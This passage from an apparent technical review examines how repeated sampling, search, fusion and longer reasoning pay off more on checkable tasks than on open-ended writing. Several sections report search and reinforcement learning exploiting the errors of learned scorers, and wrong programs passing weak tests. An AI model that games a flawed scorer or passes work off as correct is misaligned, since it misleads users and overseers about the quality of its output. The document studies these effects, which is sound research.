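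The result holds only if the model's own solutions vary widely and an attempt has a reasonable chance of being clearly better than the model's average. Otherwise, there is little to gain from marking the solutions. When Setlur and colleagues made a toy model's solutions more uniform, imitation did better than reinforcement learning. The marks must also be accurate. In the same toy task, with a fixed amount of training data, the learned verifier became less accurate as the token budget grew, and reinforcement learning probably began to exploit its errors.

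The size of the advantage is somewhat unclear. The theoretical gap shrinks as a share of the token budget, from about 1 per cent at 10,000 tokens to 0.5 per cent at 40,000. But in the toy task, the gap widened even as a share of the maximum score when training data grew along with the budget.

This is probably the closest that theory comes to showing that extra compute favours checkable work, but it compares two ways of training on tasks that all have correct answers, not checkable tasks with open-ended ones. No annotator can mark drafts of the note to subscribers simply right or wrong. A developer could use ratings instead, but errors in the ratings would then matter in all the ways described above. Or the developer could collect good notes for the model to imitate. The model should keep improving as the collection grows, but more slowly than if someone could mark its attempts reliably.

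## Experiments on repeated sampling with reliable and unreliable checks

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to judge whether a finished solution to a school mathematics problem was right, and used its scores to pick one solution from many. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. These scores can guide a search over unfinished solutions, and Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, measured how much that helps.

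### Searching under a step scorer

Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They first trained a process reward model on the human step labels that Lightman's team had released. Even plain best-of-n easily exploited this reward model, perhaps because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which differ from PaLM's. So they labeled steps automatically instead. PaLM wrote several endings from each step of a solution, and the share that reached the right answer became that step's label. This method needs an answer key only during training.

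Their main search method, beam search, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions going. With 16 partial solutions and a width of four, it runs as follows:

1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The process reward model scores each one by its estimated chance of leading to the right answer.
3. The program keeps the four highest-scoring steps and discards the other twelve.
4. The model writes four different continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
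5. The program repeats the scoring, discarding and extending until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.
6. The program adds up the scores of all finished solutions that give the same final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.

Snell and colleagues rated a finished solution by the score of its last step. Other researchers multiply the step scores or take the lowest one. The choice seems to matter little, since *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found only a marginal advantage for the last step's score over the product.

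With few attempts, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 attempts, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-n. A version that simulated up to three further steps before scoring each step generally did worse than the other methods for the same computation. Snell and colleagues think the search was exploiting the scorer, which is overoptimisation even though every maths problem has a definite right answer. Some of the solutions the search favoured ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

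The average combines different results on easy and hard problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Their explanation is that the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so selecting more strongly on its scores mainly amplifies its quirks, whereas on harder problems its guidance leads the model to correct answers it would rarely reach by chance.

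Choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the attempts, for example 16 instead of 64. These counts exclude the 2,048 attempts per problem used to estimate difficulty, so the result shows what a good allocation could achieve more than how many attempts a user would save.

Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers. Its accuracy improved over repeated revisions, but the simplest version turned about 38 per cent of correct answers back into wrong ones. A vote or a verifier still had to choose among the revisions. On questions the model could already sometimes solve, extra inference-time compute let it outperform a model about 14 times larger, but on the hardest questions the larger model was the better use of compute.

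A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best strategy depends heavily on the model, the step scorer and the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the same 500 MATH problems. Step-by-step search also wastes time, because every branch must wait for the slowest one before the program can compare them. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) put the median waiting time at roughly 20 to 55 per cent of the total, with more waiting on harder problems.

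### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make many independent attempts at each problem, without search. They gave two Llama 3 models 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: 128 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 128 harder ones from MATH, 130 theorem-proving problems for the Lean proof checker, and a collection of programming-contest problems. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which asks for repairs to real software, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem.

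Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it went from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. On the contest problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent. But the Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 tries.

Repeated attempts with a cheaper model could also cost less than a single attempt with a more expensive one. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

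The word problems had no automatic check, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common one, the one with the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. The accuracy of all three levelled off at around 100 attempts. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.44 per cent with 10,000. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

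When the number of attempts increased a hundredfold, the share of problems for which no attempt was correct fell about elevenfold, which is close to the 1/√n pattern described earlier. Hardly any of this improvement appeared in the answers the system returned. Iyengar reported that an average attempt by the same model solved 27 per cent of 128 competition problems. Relative to that rough baseline, selection captured about a quarter of the possible gain at 100 attempts and a fifth at 10,000.

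These mathematics problems have definite answers, and the benchmark's answer key could have settled each one instantly, but the system had no access to the key when it chose an answer. A word problem without a key responds to extra inference-time compute much as an open-ended task does. What matters in this experiment is whether the system has a check available when it chooses.

Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in over 90 per cent. This suggests that the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, and that a better verifier would usually have had sound reasoning to detect. They did not check solutions to MATH problems in this way, and guessing probably inflates coverage there somewhat. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right on 0.27 per cent of its attempts, reached 57 per cent coverage on MATH with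 10,000 tries.

In the coding experiments, the same tests selected and graded the programs, so a wrong program that passed them counted as a solution. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 per cent of the problems also had test suites that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, although removing these problems changed the results little. In the contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Of the three sets with automatic checks, only the Lean proofs had a check that reliably rejected wrong answers.

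### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Stroebl and colleagues used one set of tests to choose programs and a more thorough set to grade them. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with a few tests per exercise. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false positive. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, and removed tasks with faulty tests. The models ranged from small open ones such as Code Llama 7B to GPT-4o.

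The mistakes were ordinary. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, an early code model, also removed the decimal part of each number, so 2.5 became 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program removed duplicates from a list that it should only have sorted.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the original tests accepted 25 per cent of wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues describe the model's performance by dividing the tasks into two groups. Its success rate is 87 per cent on the easy tasks, which make up 58 per cent of the total, and 13 per cent on the hard tasks, which make up the other 42 per cent. A single attempt is therefore right about 56 per cent of the time. Given the false-positive rate, accuracy cannot exceed about 72 per cent, however many attempts the model makes. Extra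 attempts help, but they close less than half the gap to a perfect score.

As in the earlier example with easy and hard requests, a program that passes after several failures is less likely to be correct. With these figures, about 84 per cent of programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 42 per cent of those where the first pass comes on the third attempt. Stroebl and colleagues tested this effect by shuffling 200 real attempts per task 1,000 times and stopping at the first pass. When they set the harm from a faulty program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared.

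Among programs that passed the tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often, and the error rate rose almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy fell. Several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o with any number of tries. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write fragile solutions because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the pattern doesn't establish it, because a lower success rate alone would produce the same pattern even if the tests caught every model's mistakes equally often.

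Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than one in ten passing programs was wrong, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. Better tests would therefore raise the ceiling. But people had written the original tests for these exercises, and a user with a new problem will often have none. Stroebl and colleagues did not examine tests written by language models, which might reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

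They also asked for particular naming styles, short lines and comments, which the tests did not check. For every model, incorrect programs that passed the original tests followed these instructions less often than correct programs did. In this case, a more accurate check on correctness would probably have improved style and commenting too.

### Newer models and less variety

The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones solve most of these exercises on the first attempt. Later work suggests that repeated sampling still helps on harder checkable tasks, but by less than in Brown and colleagues' most striking results. *FindStatBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for mathematical structures. On a 497-task subset, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote a perfect program for 37 per cent of tasks with a single attempt, and for 46.9 per cent with at least one of five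 attempts. On the full set of 2,329 tasks, picking the best result from eleven models gave a similar gain of 11 points over the best single model.

Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial exposure to text, can reduce the variety that repeated sampling depends on. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares 14 models before and after this stage. On the tasks where post-training did the most harm, the trained model had come to either always succeed or always fail, so 128 attempts did no better than one. These tasks were chosen from one extreme of a ranking, and those at the other extreme showed the opposite pattern, so they don't represent the typical effect. They do show that a model can be very reliable on its first attempt and gain nothing from retries.

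*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* examines temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. It reports that gains from repeated sampling at a single temperature eventually stop, and some hard questions stay unsolved however many attempts the model makes. Different temperatures solve different questions, so varying the temperature may solve some of those that remain. Large runs at one temperature can therefore understate what a model can produce.

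Sometimes generating a good answer is still the main difficulty. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests a system that decides when to stop exploring, reports that on the BabyVision benchmark more exploration produced more disagreement and no correct answer that the system could extract. In robotics, the selection step can make results worse. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested best-of-n on a robot-control model in simulated kitchens, and the only selector that a real robot could have used did worse than picking at random. The paper also reports a silent fault in the simulator's images that affected compute-heavy runs, so some apparent effects of extra compute were caused by this fault.

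### Drafts without an answer key

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) had a model write up to 30 versions of a paper title or product review in a particular user's style, and graded each one by how much its wording overlapped with the text the user actually wrote. When the highest-graded version was chosen, its grade rose with the number of versions at close to the rate that theory predicts for the best of n random draws. Five to ten versions were enough to beat a model trained on the user's earlier writing. A working system wouldn't have the user's text to compare against, so these results measure the potential gain.

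A specialised scorer can capture some of that potential. *StoryAlign* (2026) trained a fairly small reward model to judge stories, then had it and other reward models each choose from 16 stories written for the same premise. When the choices were compared in pairs using human rankings, the specialised model's choice lost fewer than 30 per cent of the comparisons. It therefore chose better than the other models, but these comparisons do not measure how close its choices came to the best of the 16.

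The most direct evidence on professional work comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers and accountants. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the company's own language model, summarises a study of many inference-time methods on open-ended tasks. That study, *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild* (Davide Romano and colleagues, August 2026), compared best-of-n, beam search, repeated refinement and several other methods, giving each the same token budget.

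The best draft in the pool improved steadily as the pool grew. Chen and colleagues call the gap between an average draft and the best one the headroom. Selecting drafts with a reward model recovered about 15 per cent of this headroom. For example, if an average draft scored 60 and the best scored 80, the draft the reward model ranked highest would score about 63. In the normal model from selection theory, the share recovered equals the correlation between the reward model's score and quality, so 15 per cent would imply a correlation of about 0.15. They report only that the correlation was weak and that selecting by the reward model's score was close to random at every budget.

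Search guided by step scores worsened the results because the drafts it kept became too similar. The same technique had helped Snell and colleagues on moderately hard mathematics problems. Their scorer was trained on labels based on known right answers, and open-ended legal questions have no equivalent source of labels.

The best method, fusion, recovered about 40 per cent of the headroom, which would bring the score in the example to about 68. In fusion, the model reads several drafts together with the original request and writes a new answer that draws on all of them, instead of choosing one. If one draft of the newsletter organiser's note explained the mailing mistake well and another gave clearer instructions, the fused note could do both, and could in principle be better than any single draft.

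For their finished model, Chen and colleagues settled on three drafts and one fusing step, which they count as four samples. Gains over a single attempt ranged from 1.42 to 8.77 points:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Fusion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic legal tests (average of three) | 68.4 | 70.7 | 2.3 |
| Lawyers' own queries | 89.2 | 91.1 | 1.9 |
| Final review of contracts | 56.3 | 58.7 | 2.4 |
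| Legal research | 73.4 | 78.6 | 5.2 |
| Tax questions | 44.0 | 52.8 | 8.8 |
| Financial analysis | 39.0 | 42.1 | 3.1 |
| Factuality | 73.7 | 75.1 | 1.4 |
| Long documents | 73.0 | 74.8 | 1.8 |

The three largest gains were on tests of legal research, tax and finance, all scored by an outside company, Vals AI. This makes it less likely that the improvement merely reflects the developer's own way of grading. But the table gives no margins of error, and it compares roughly four model calls with one. Some of the work is also not open-ended, since two of the three academic legal tests are multiple-choice exams.

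When Chen and colleagues increased the number of samples from four to eight, results stayed flat or got worse on four of five benchmark families. So fusion also has a selection gap, since the model seems unable to use the extra samples.

Fusion helped less after further training. On four benchmark families, it raised the average score of the original open model, Qwen3.5-397B, by 6.1 points, but raised that of Thomson, the further-trained model, by only 2.0. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single attempt, while the original model scored 71.2 with fusion, at about four times the cost per answer. Someone who plans to answer many similar questions may therefore do better to pay for training once than to pay for fusion on every answer.

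### How much of the problem is choosing

Brown and colleagues' word problems provide the best evidence that choosing a correct answer from the samples is the bottleneck. Checking against an answer key showed that the samples for nearly every problem included correct answers, but the available selection methods missed most of them. BabyVision and the hardest MATH problems in Snell and colleagues' study are exceptions, because the models rarely produced a correct answer.

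The evidence is weaker for open-ended work because the grades are noisy. If a judge's grades vary at random, the highest grade will rise with the number of drafts even when all the drafts are equally good. Chen and colleagues used model judges to grade the open-ended answers in their own benchmarks and validated those judges against human experts, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Some of the measured headroom is probably grading noise, in which case reward models and fusion recovered more than 15 and 40 per cent of the real headroom, respectively. Experts could test this by comparing the top-graded drafts with ordinary ones without knowing which was which.

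None of these studies tests the same model with the same budget on matched checkable and open-ended tasks, so they can't measure the advantage of having a check. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier comparisons for not showing users which method to choose for a given kind of task. The studies here do show that the disadvantage of working without a check depends partly on the method. On the Thomson Reuters tasks, switching from reward-model selection to fusion more than doubled the recovered gain without any new way of checking answers.

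This matters for prompted goals because best-of-n selects the final answer by score, whereas in fusion the model writes the final answer with the user's request in its context, so the request can influence the result in ways that no score captures. Fusion may still somewhat favour qualities that can be measured. When graders work from a list of expected points, as in one of the academic legal tests, an answer that combines several drafts is likely to cover more of the list, whether or not a lawyer would find it more useful.

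## Experiments on longer reasoning across kinds of task

In fusion, a model reads several drafts and writes a better one. Long reasoning does something similar within a single answer, without a separate program to pick a winner. It has still helped far more with mathematics than with prose, which suggests that measurability bias doesn't come only from scoring finished answers. However, some tasks with definite answers have also gained little.

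### Search within one answer

Suppose the newsletter organiser asks a reasoning model for the function that removes duplicate addresses. The model might start by comparing each address with the ones before it. It tries this on a short invented list, finds that Ana@club.org and ana@club.org both remain, then goes back and converts every address to lower case first. This is a small search in which the model itself proposes, checks and backtracks. Each new idea can draw on what went wrong with the last one, unlike in twenty independent attempts.

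Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards teaches these habits without developers having to write them in by hand. Chains of reasoning in which the model catches a mistake reach the right answer more often than chains in which it misses one, so training makes catching mistakes more likely, even if the program checks only the final answer. Training also makes long chains more likely where they improve results. The organiser's note to subscribers has no such check, so training can't teach these habits as reliably there.

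Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a mathematical reason why intermediate steps help at all. They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers, exactly one of which is right. They argue that the error of a model that chooses in one go grows as N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions that the model effectively uses to represent the question. If the model instead makes n smaller choices with m options each, so that m^n = N, its error is at most proportional to

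n × m^(2/d)

With 4,096 possible answers and d = 3, a value they use for illustration, the formula gives:

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 15 |
| 12 | 2 | 19 |

Splitting the choice into steps helps a great deal at first, but too many steps make the result worse, because each step adds a chance of error. With only four possible answers, two steps are already worse than one (3.2 against 2.5). The calculation leaves out backtracking, which could make long chains more useful than they appear in the table. It also assumes a single right answer, so it does not apply to the organiser's note.

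### Training and computation as separate causes

Training on checkable rewards may have taught models to reason well about mathematics but poorly about newsletters. If so, different training could remove this bias toward checkable tasks. But extra reasoning steps may help more on some tasks however developers train the model, in which case the bias would return whenever people used more computation.

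The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to measure how much of the gains of reasoning models comes from training and how much from longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its starting point. When accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of answer length, the reasoning model's results lie close to a straight line. Ord used this line to estimate the reasoning model's accuracy at the earlier model's answer length. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the earlier model's accuracy to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

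| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the benefit to training, based on the reasoning model's results with its thinking switched off. But even then the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so Ord attributed some of that half to the longer answers instead.

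The analysis covers only one company's models, and a straight line cannot fit scores near 0 or 100 per cent, which matters most for the mock AIME. The analysis also can't settle which cause produces a bias. The 28-point gain on MATH came from longer reasoning by a model trained to use it, and Ord had no results for the earlier model writing 30 times as much. All three benchmarks have answer keys, so they can't show whether open-ended work gains less.

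Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes a broader reading of such figures. Models now take on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. If a model spends ten times as many tokens on a project that would take a person ten times as long, it is using no more tokens for the same amount of work. The post predicts that extra compute will still help on easy-to-check work even when returns are poor, for example when it takes eight times the compute to double the length of task a model can complete. Inference-time compute would then favor easy-to-check tasks, but the post's graphs use invented data, so this is an informed guess.

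### Comparisons from before and just after reasoning models

Evidence from before reasoning models became common helps separate the two causes. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied chain of thought, which means prompting an ordinary model to work through steps before answering. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared this with answering directly, in a total of 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

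Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95 per cent of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Chain of thought helped these models mainly by letting them carry out calculations, and handing the model's plan to a conventional solver worked even better.

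The imbalance therefore existed before developers trained models at scale to reason at length for checkable rewards. That makes it less likely that such training is the only cause, although Sprague and colleagues note that developers were already training their models to reason step by step.

These results also show that a question can have a definite answer without having a structure that a model can calculate with. The commonsense and reading-comprehension tests had answer keys, but the models gained almost nothing from longer reasoning on them, because a model can't use the key while working out its answer. In algebra, a model can check its solution by substituting it into the equation, but it has no such test for a question about where one could hold a cup to catch water. Sprague and colleagues also tried one benchmark of free-form answers, graded by another model, and found a mild improvement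 from planning first.

Some of the mathematical advantage may not require reasoning before the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer immediately and justify the answer afterwards, so the justification could not influence it. Scores still rose by an average of 25 per cent on one set of mathematics competitions and 3 to 4 per cent on two broad tests of knowledge and logic. These are relative gains, which look large when a model starts near zero. On a harder competition, the relative gain was 23 per cent, but for the ten open models this was only about one percentage point.

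*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study, compares nine models, five of them trained for longer reasoning, on eight tasks ranging from olympiad mathematics and calendar planning to mazes and route-finding. Although every task has a checkable answer, the benefit of reasoning models varied. They improved results on all eight tasks, but by different amounts, and the gains shrank as problems became harder. On graduate-level science questions, they did worse in chemistry and biology than in physics, despite using more tokens. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost the same accuracy.

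The Microsoft researchers also tested how well an ordinary model could do with five attempts and a perfect verifier. The best reasoning model's single attempt beat the weakest model's best of five by only 3.5 points on the science questions and 5.5 points on a spatial reasoning test. Luck probably narrows these gaps, because both tests are multiple choice and five random guesses among four options would include the right one about 76 per cent of the time. The reasoning models kept a large lead on harder tasks with many possible answers, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

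### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran a broader test with newer models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. They used three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The main experiment had five benchmarks:

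- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions from many academic fields. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by repeated guessing.
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software.
- TerminalBench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line.
- HealthBench Hard, in which models reply to health conversations and a judge model marks the replies against lists of points written by physicians.

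Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. A model summarised its earlier work when its working memory filled up, then continued. After submitting an answer, it could refine it or try something different up to 999 times, but the run ended early if three consecutive submissions were essentially the same. In one condition, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, the feedback showed whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and a fully correct answer ended the run. Every model attempted every task five times in each condition.

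All the models ran at high reasoning effort with the same limit on thinking in each call. The experiment therefore varied the total amount of work, including tool use and revision, rather than the length of a single chain of reasoning.

The next table pools both conditions and shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the largest one tested. Where published budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest.

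| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The contrast between FrontierMath and HealthBench is weak evidence of measurability bias, though it is in the expected direction. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than one and a half problems, and the margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. Newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training.

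Results on the two software benchmarks are about as easy to check as those of any real work, but scores rose very little. The usual budgets for these benchmarks were already large, and the experiment less than doubled them. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit, as were all ten models on a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, where the limit was 50 million tokens. The small software gains show that the usual budgets already captured most of the benefit available from this method. They are weak evidence of how much software work gains from compute overall.

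On HealthBench, the permitted budget was about 600 times the usual one, but the models left most of it unused. Nearly every run ended because the model kept submitting the same answer.

### What feedback and repeated attempts added

McFadyen and colleagues then compared each run's first submission with its best one, and one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any submission succeeded. On HealthBench, where scores are continuous, success meant a score above 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores.

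| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

Feedback produced an extra gain on Humanity's Last Exam even though the scoring rule was the same in both conditions. A correct submission counted whether or not the model was told it was correct, so the extra gain did not come from better selection. Without feedback, 98 per cent of runs ended with the model repeating itself. When the model was told its answer was wrong, it kept looking and often found the right one. A verifier can therefore improve the answers a model generates as well as the choice among finished answers. However, few people with an unsolved specialist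 question have anyone to tell them that an answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues say that this kind of feedback is most realistic where a check already exists, as with running code or formal proofs.

HealthBench is the clearest contrary evidence in the study. It gained as much from resubmission as the software tasks did, and more than any other benchmark from separate runs. Scores for open-ended answers evidently vary a lot. But these gains are based on the best answer produced, and a patient receives one answer without knowing which of several would have scored highest. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Results did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution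 kept it.

This is the same selection gap, but within a single run. It may be partly fixable, since a small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### Why reasoning adds little to writing

The UK experiment can't separate the effects of training and computation, because every model in it had reasoning training and reasoned at high effort. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with thinking switched on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so the difference in results shows what thinking adds when training is fixed.

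| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Share of the remaining gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 | 2% |
| HelloBench (writing) | 71.9 | 72.2 | 1% |
| MATH 500 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 73% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 59% |

The researchers had another model label the steps in the reasoning of Qwen and DeepSeek models. On mathematics, the models often verified their work and backtracked, which helped them reach correct answers. On writing, they mostly divided the task into parts, as in an outline, and rarely checked a draft or changed course.

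Liu and colleagues then taught Qwen3-8B the missing habits. To create training data, they had one model write a draft, a judge model criticise it against a list of criteria, and the first model rewrite the criticism as its own reflections before revising. They kept revisions that raised the score and trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 such examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded both the final text and useful reflections. The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8.

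Most of this large gain did not depend on reflection. A comparison model trained on ordinary distilled examples and then with reinforcement learning reached 80.2. The new examples raised this to 82.2, and rewarding reflection raised it to 83.8. The habits of checking and revising therefore account for perhaps 3.6 of the 12 points. None of these comparisons tested the trained model with its thinking switched off, so better first drafts may explain some of those 3.6 points.

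The result still supports training as one cause of the bias. The original model did little to check its writing, and a modest amount of training changed that. The training did need a way to score the writing, so it used a judge with written criteria instead of an answer key.

### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Reasoning alone has a limit on checkable work as well. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, point out that a model thinking to itself, or writing many attempts, works only from its training and the prompt. Running a program can tell it something new. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard programming tasks and compared four ways of spending up to 20,000 tokens on each:

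| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 73.3% |
| Many attempts, with the real tests picking the best | 86.7% |
| One agent that runs its code and revises | 97.8% |
| A writer and a reviewer that use the results of running the code | 100% |

The successful revisions typically fixed one overlooked case, such as an off-by-one boundary. The model saw the failing test's input, expected result and actual result, and rewrote the relevant part.

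Each task is worth 6.7 percentage points, the model is now old, and reasoning alone had only one run. With a different division of the budget, reasoning alone also reached 86.7 per cent, so the 73.3 per cent figure understates what it can do. The same tests supplied the feedback and graded the final program, which favours the methods that received the test results. A fairer comparison would grade all four methods on tests not used for feedback.

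Li and Shi acknowledge that their information argument limits information and does not directly limit achievable quality. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can make a lot of progress by thinking. The limit matters more when the missing fact lies outside the prompt. Running the organiser's function on the real mailing list might reveal addresses with stray spaces. For the note, the missing fact is how subscribers will take it, and no amount of thinking or testing on the organiser's computer can supply that.

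### Following the rest of the instructions

A prompted goal often includes conditions on how to do the work. Several studies suggest that reasoning can make models worse at following these conditions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on two instruction-following benchmarks. One, IFEval, sets simple conditions such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times. Explicit reasoning often lowered compliance, and the models paid less attention to the words stating the conditions as they wrote their answers, which the paper offers as a partial explanation.

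*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) examined both possible causes, training and computation at the time of use, and found that each contributed. Compliance fell when the researchers lengthened the reasoning of finished models by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. It also fell with reinforcement learning that favoured longer chains. Repeating the instructions improved compliance but led to somewhat fewer correct answers.

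The newest of these studies, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), finds a more mixed effect. It compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights and prompts. Thinking changed the result on 10 to 20 per cent of IFEval prompts, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Models got better at conditions that call for planning and worse at those that call for precision. The loss on precision was 8.5 percentage points, but only about 2 when the researchers compared answers of similar length, so most of it was associated with a change in answer length. Four models from another family, Hunyuan, showed the same split, although the overall effect of thinking was in the opposite direction.

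These results fit better with the idea that reasoning helps with whatever training rewarded than with the idea that it helps with whatever is easy to measure, since a program can check all of the example conditions exactly. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets no reward for still following a word limit after thousands of tokens of algebra. Someone who asks for a function with comments a beginner could follow might get a better function but worse comments.

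This kind of harm looks fairly easy to reduce. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), inserting guidance directly into the model's reasoning improved compliance on IFEval across several reasoning models. Developers can also reward compliance in training when a program can check it, though a condition such as "sound apologetic but not grovelling" would still need a judge.

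### Whether the score can register an improvement

Every comparison between mathematics and open-ended work relies on two different kinds of score. Researchers check mathematical answers against an answer key, but they grade health advice or essays using a list of criteria, a judge model or both. If scores on open-ended work stop rising with longer reasoning, the answers may have stopped improving, or the grading method may be unable to detect the improvement.

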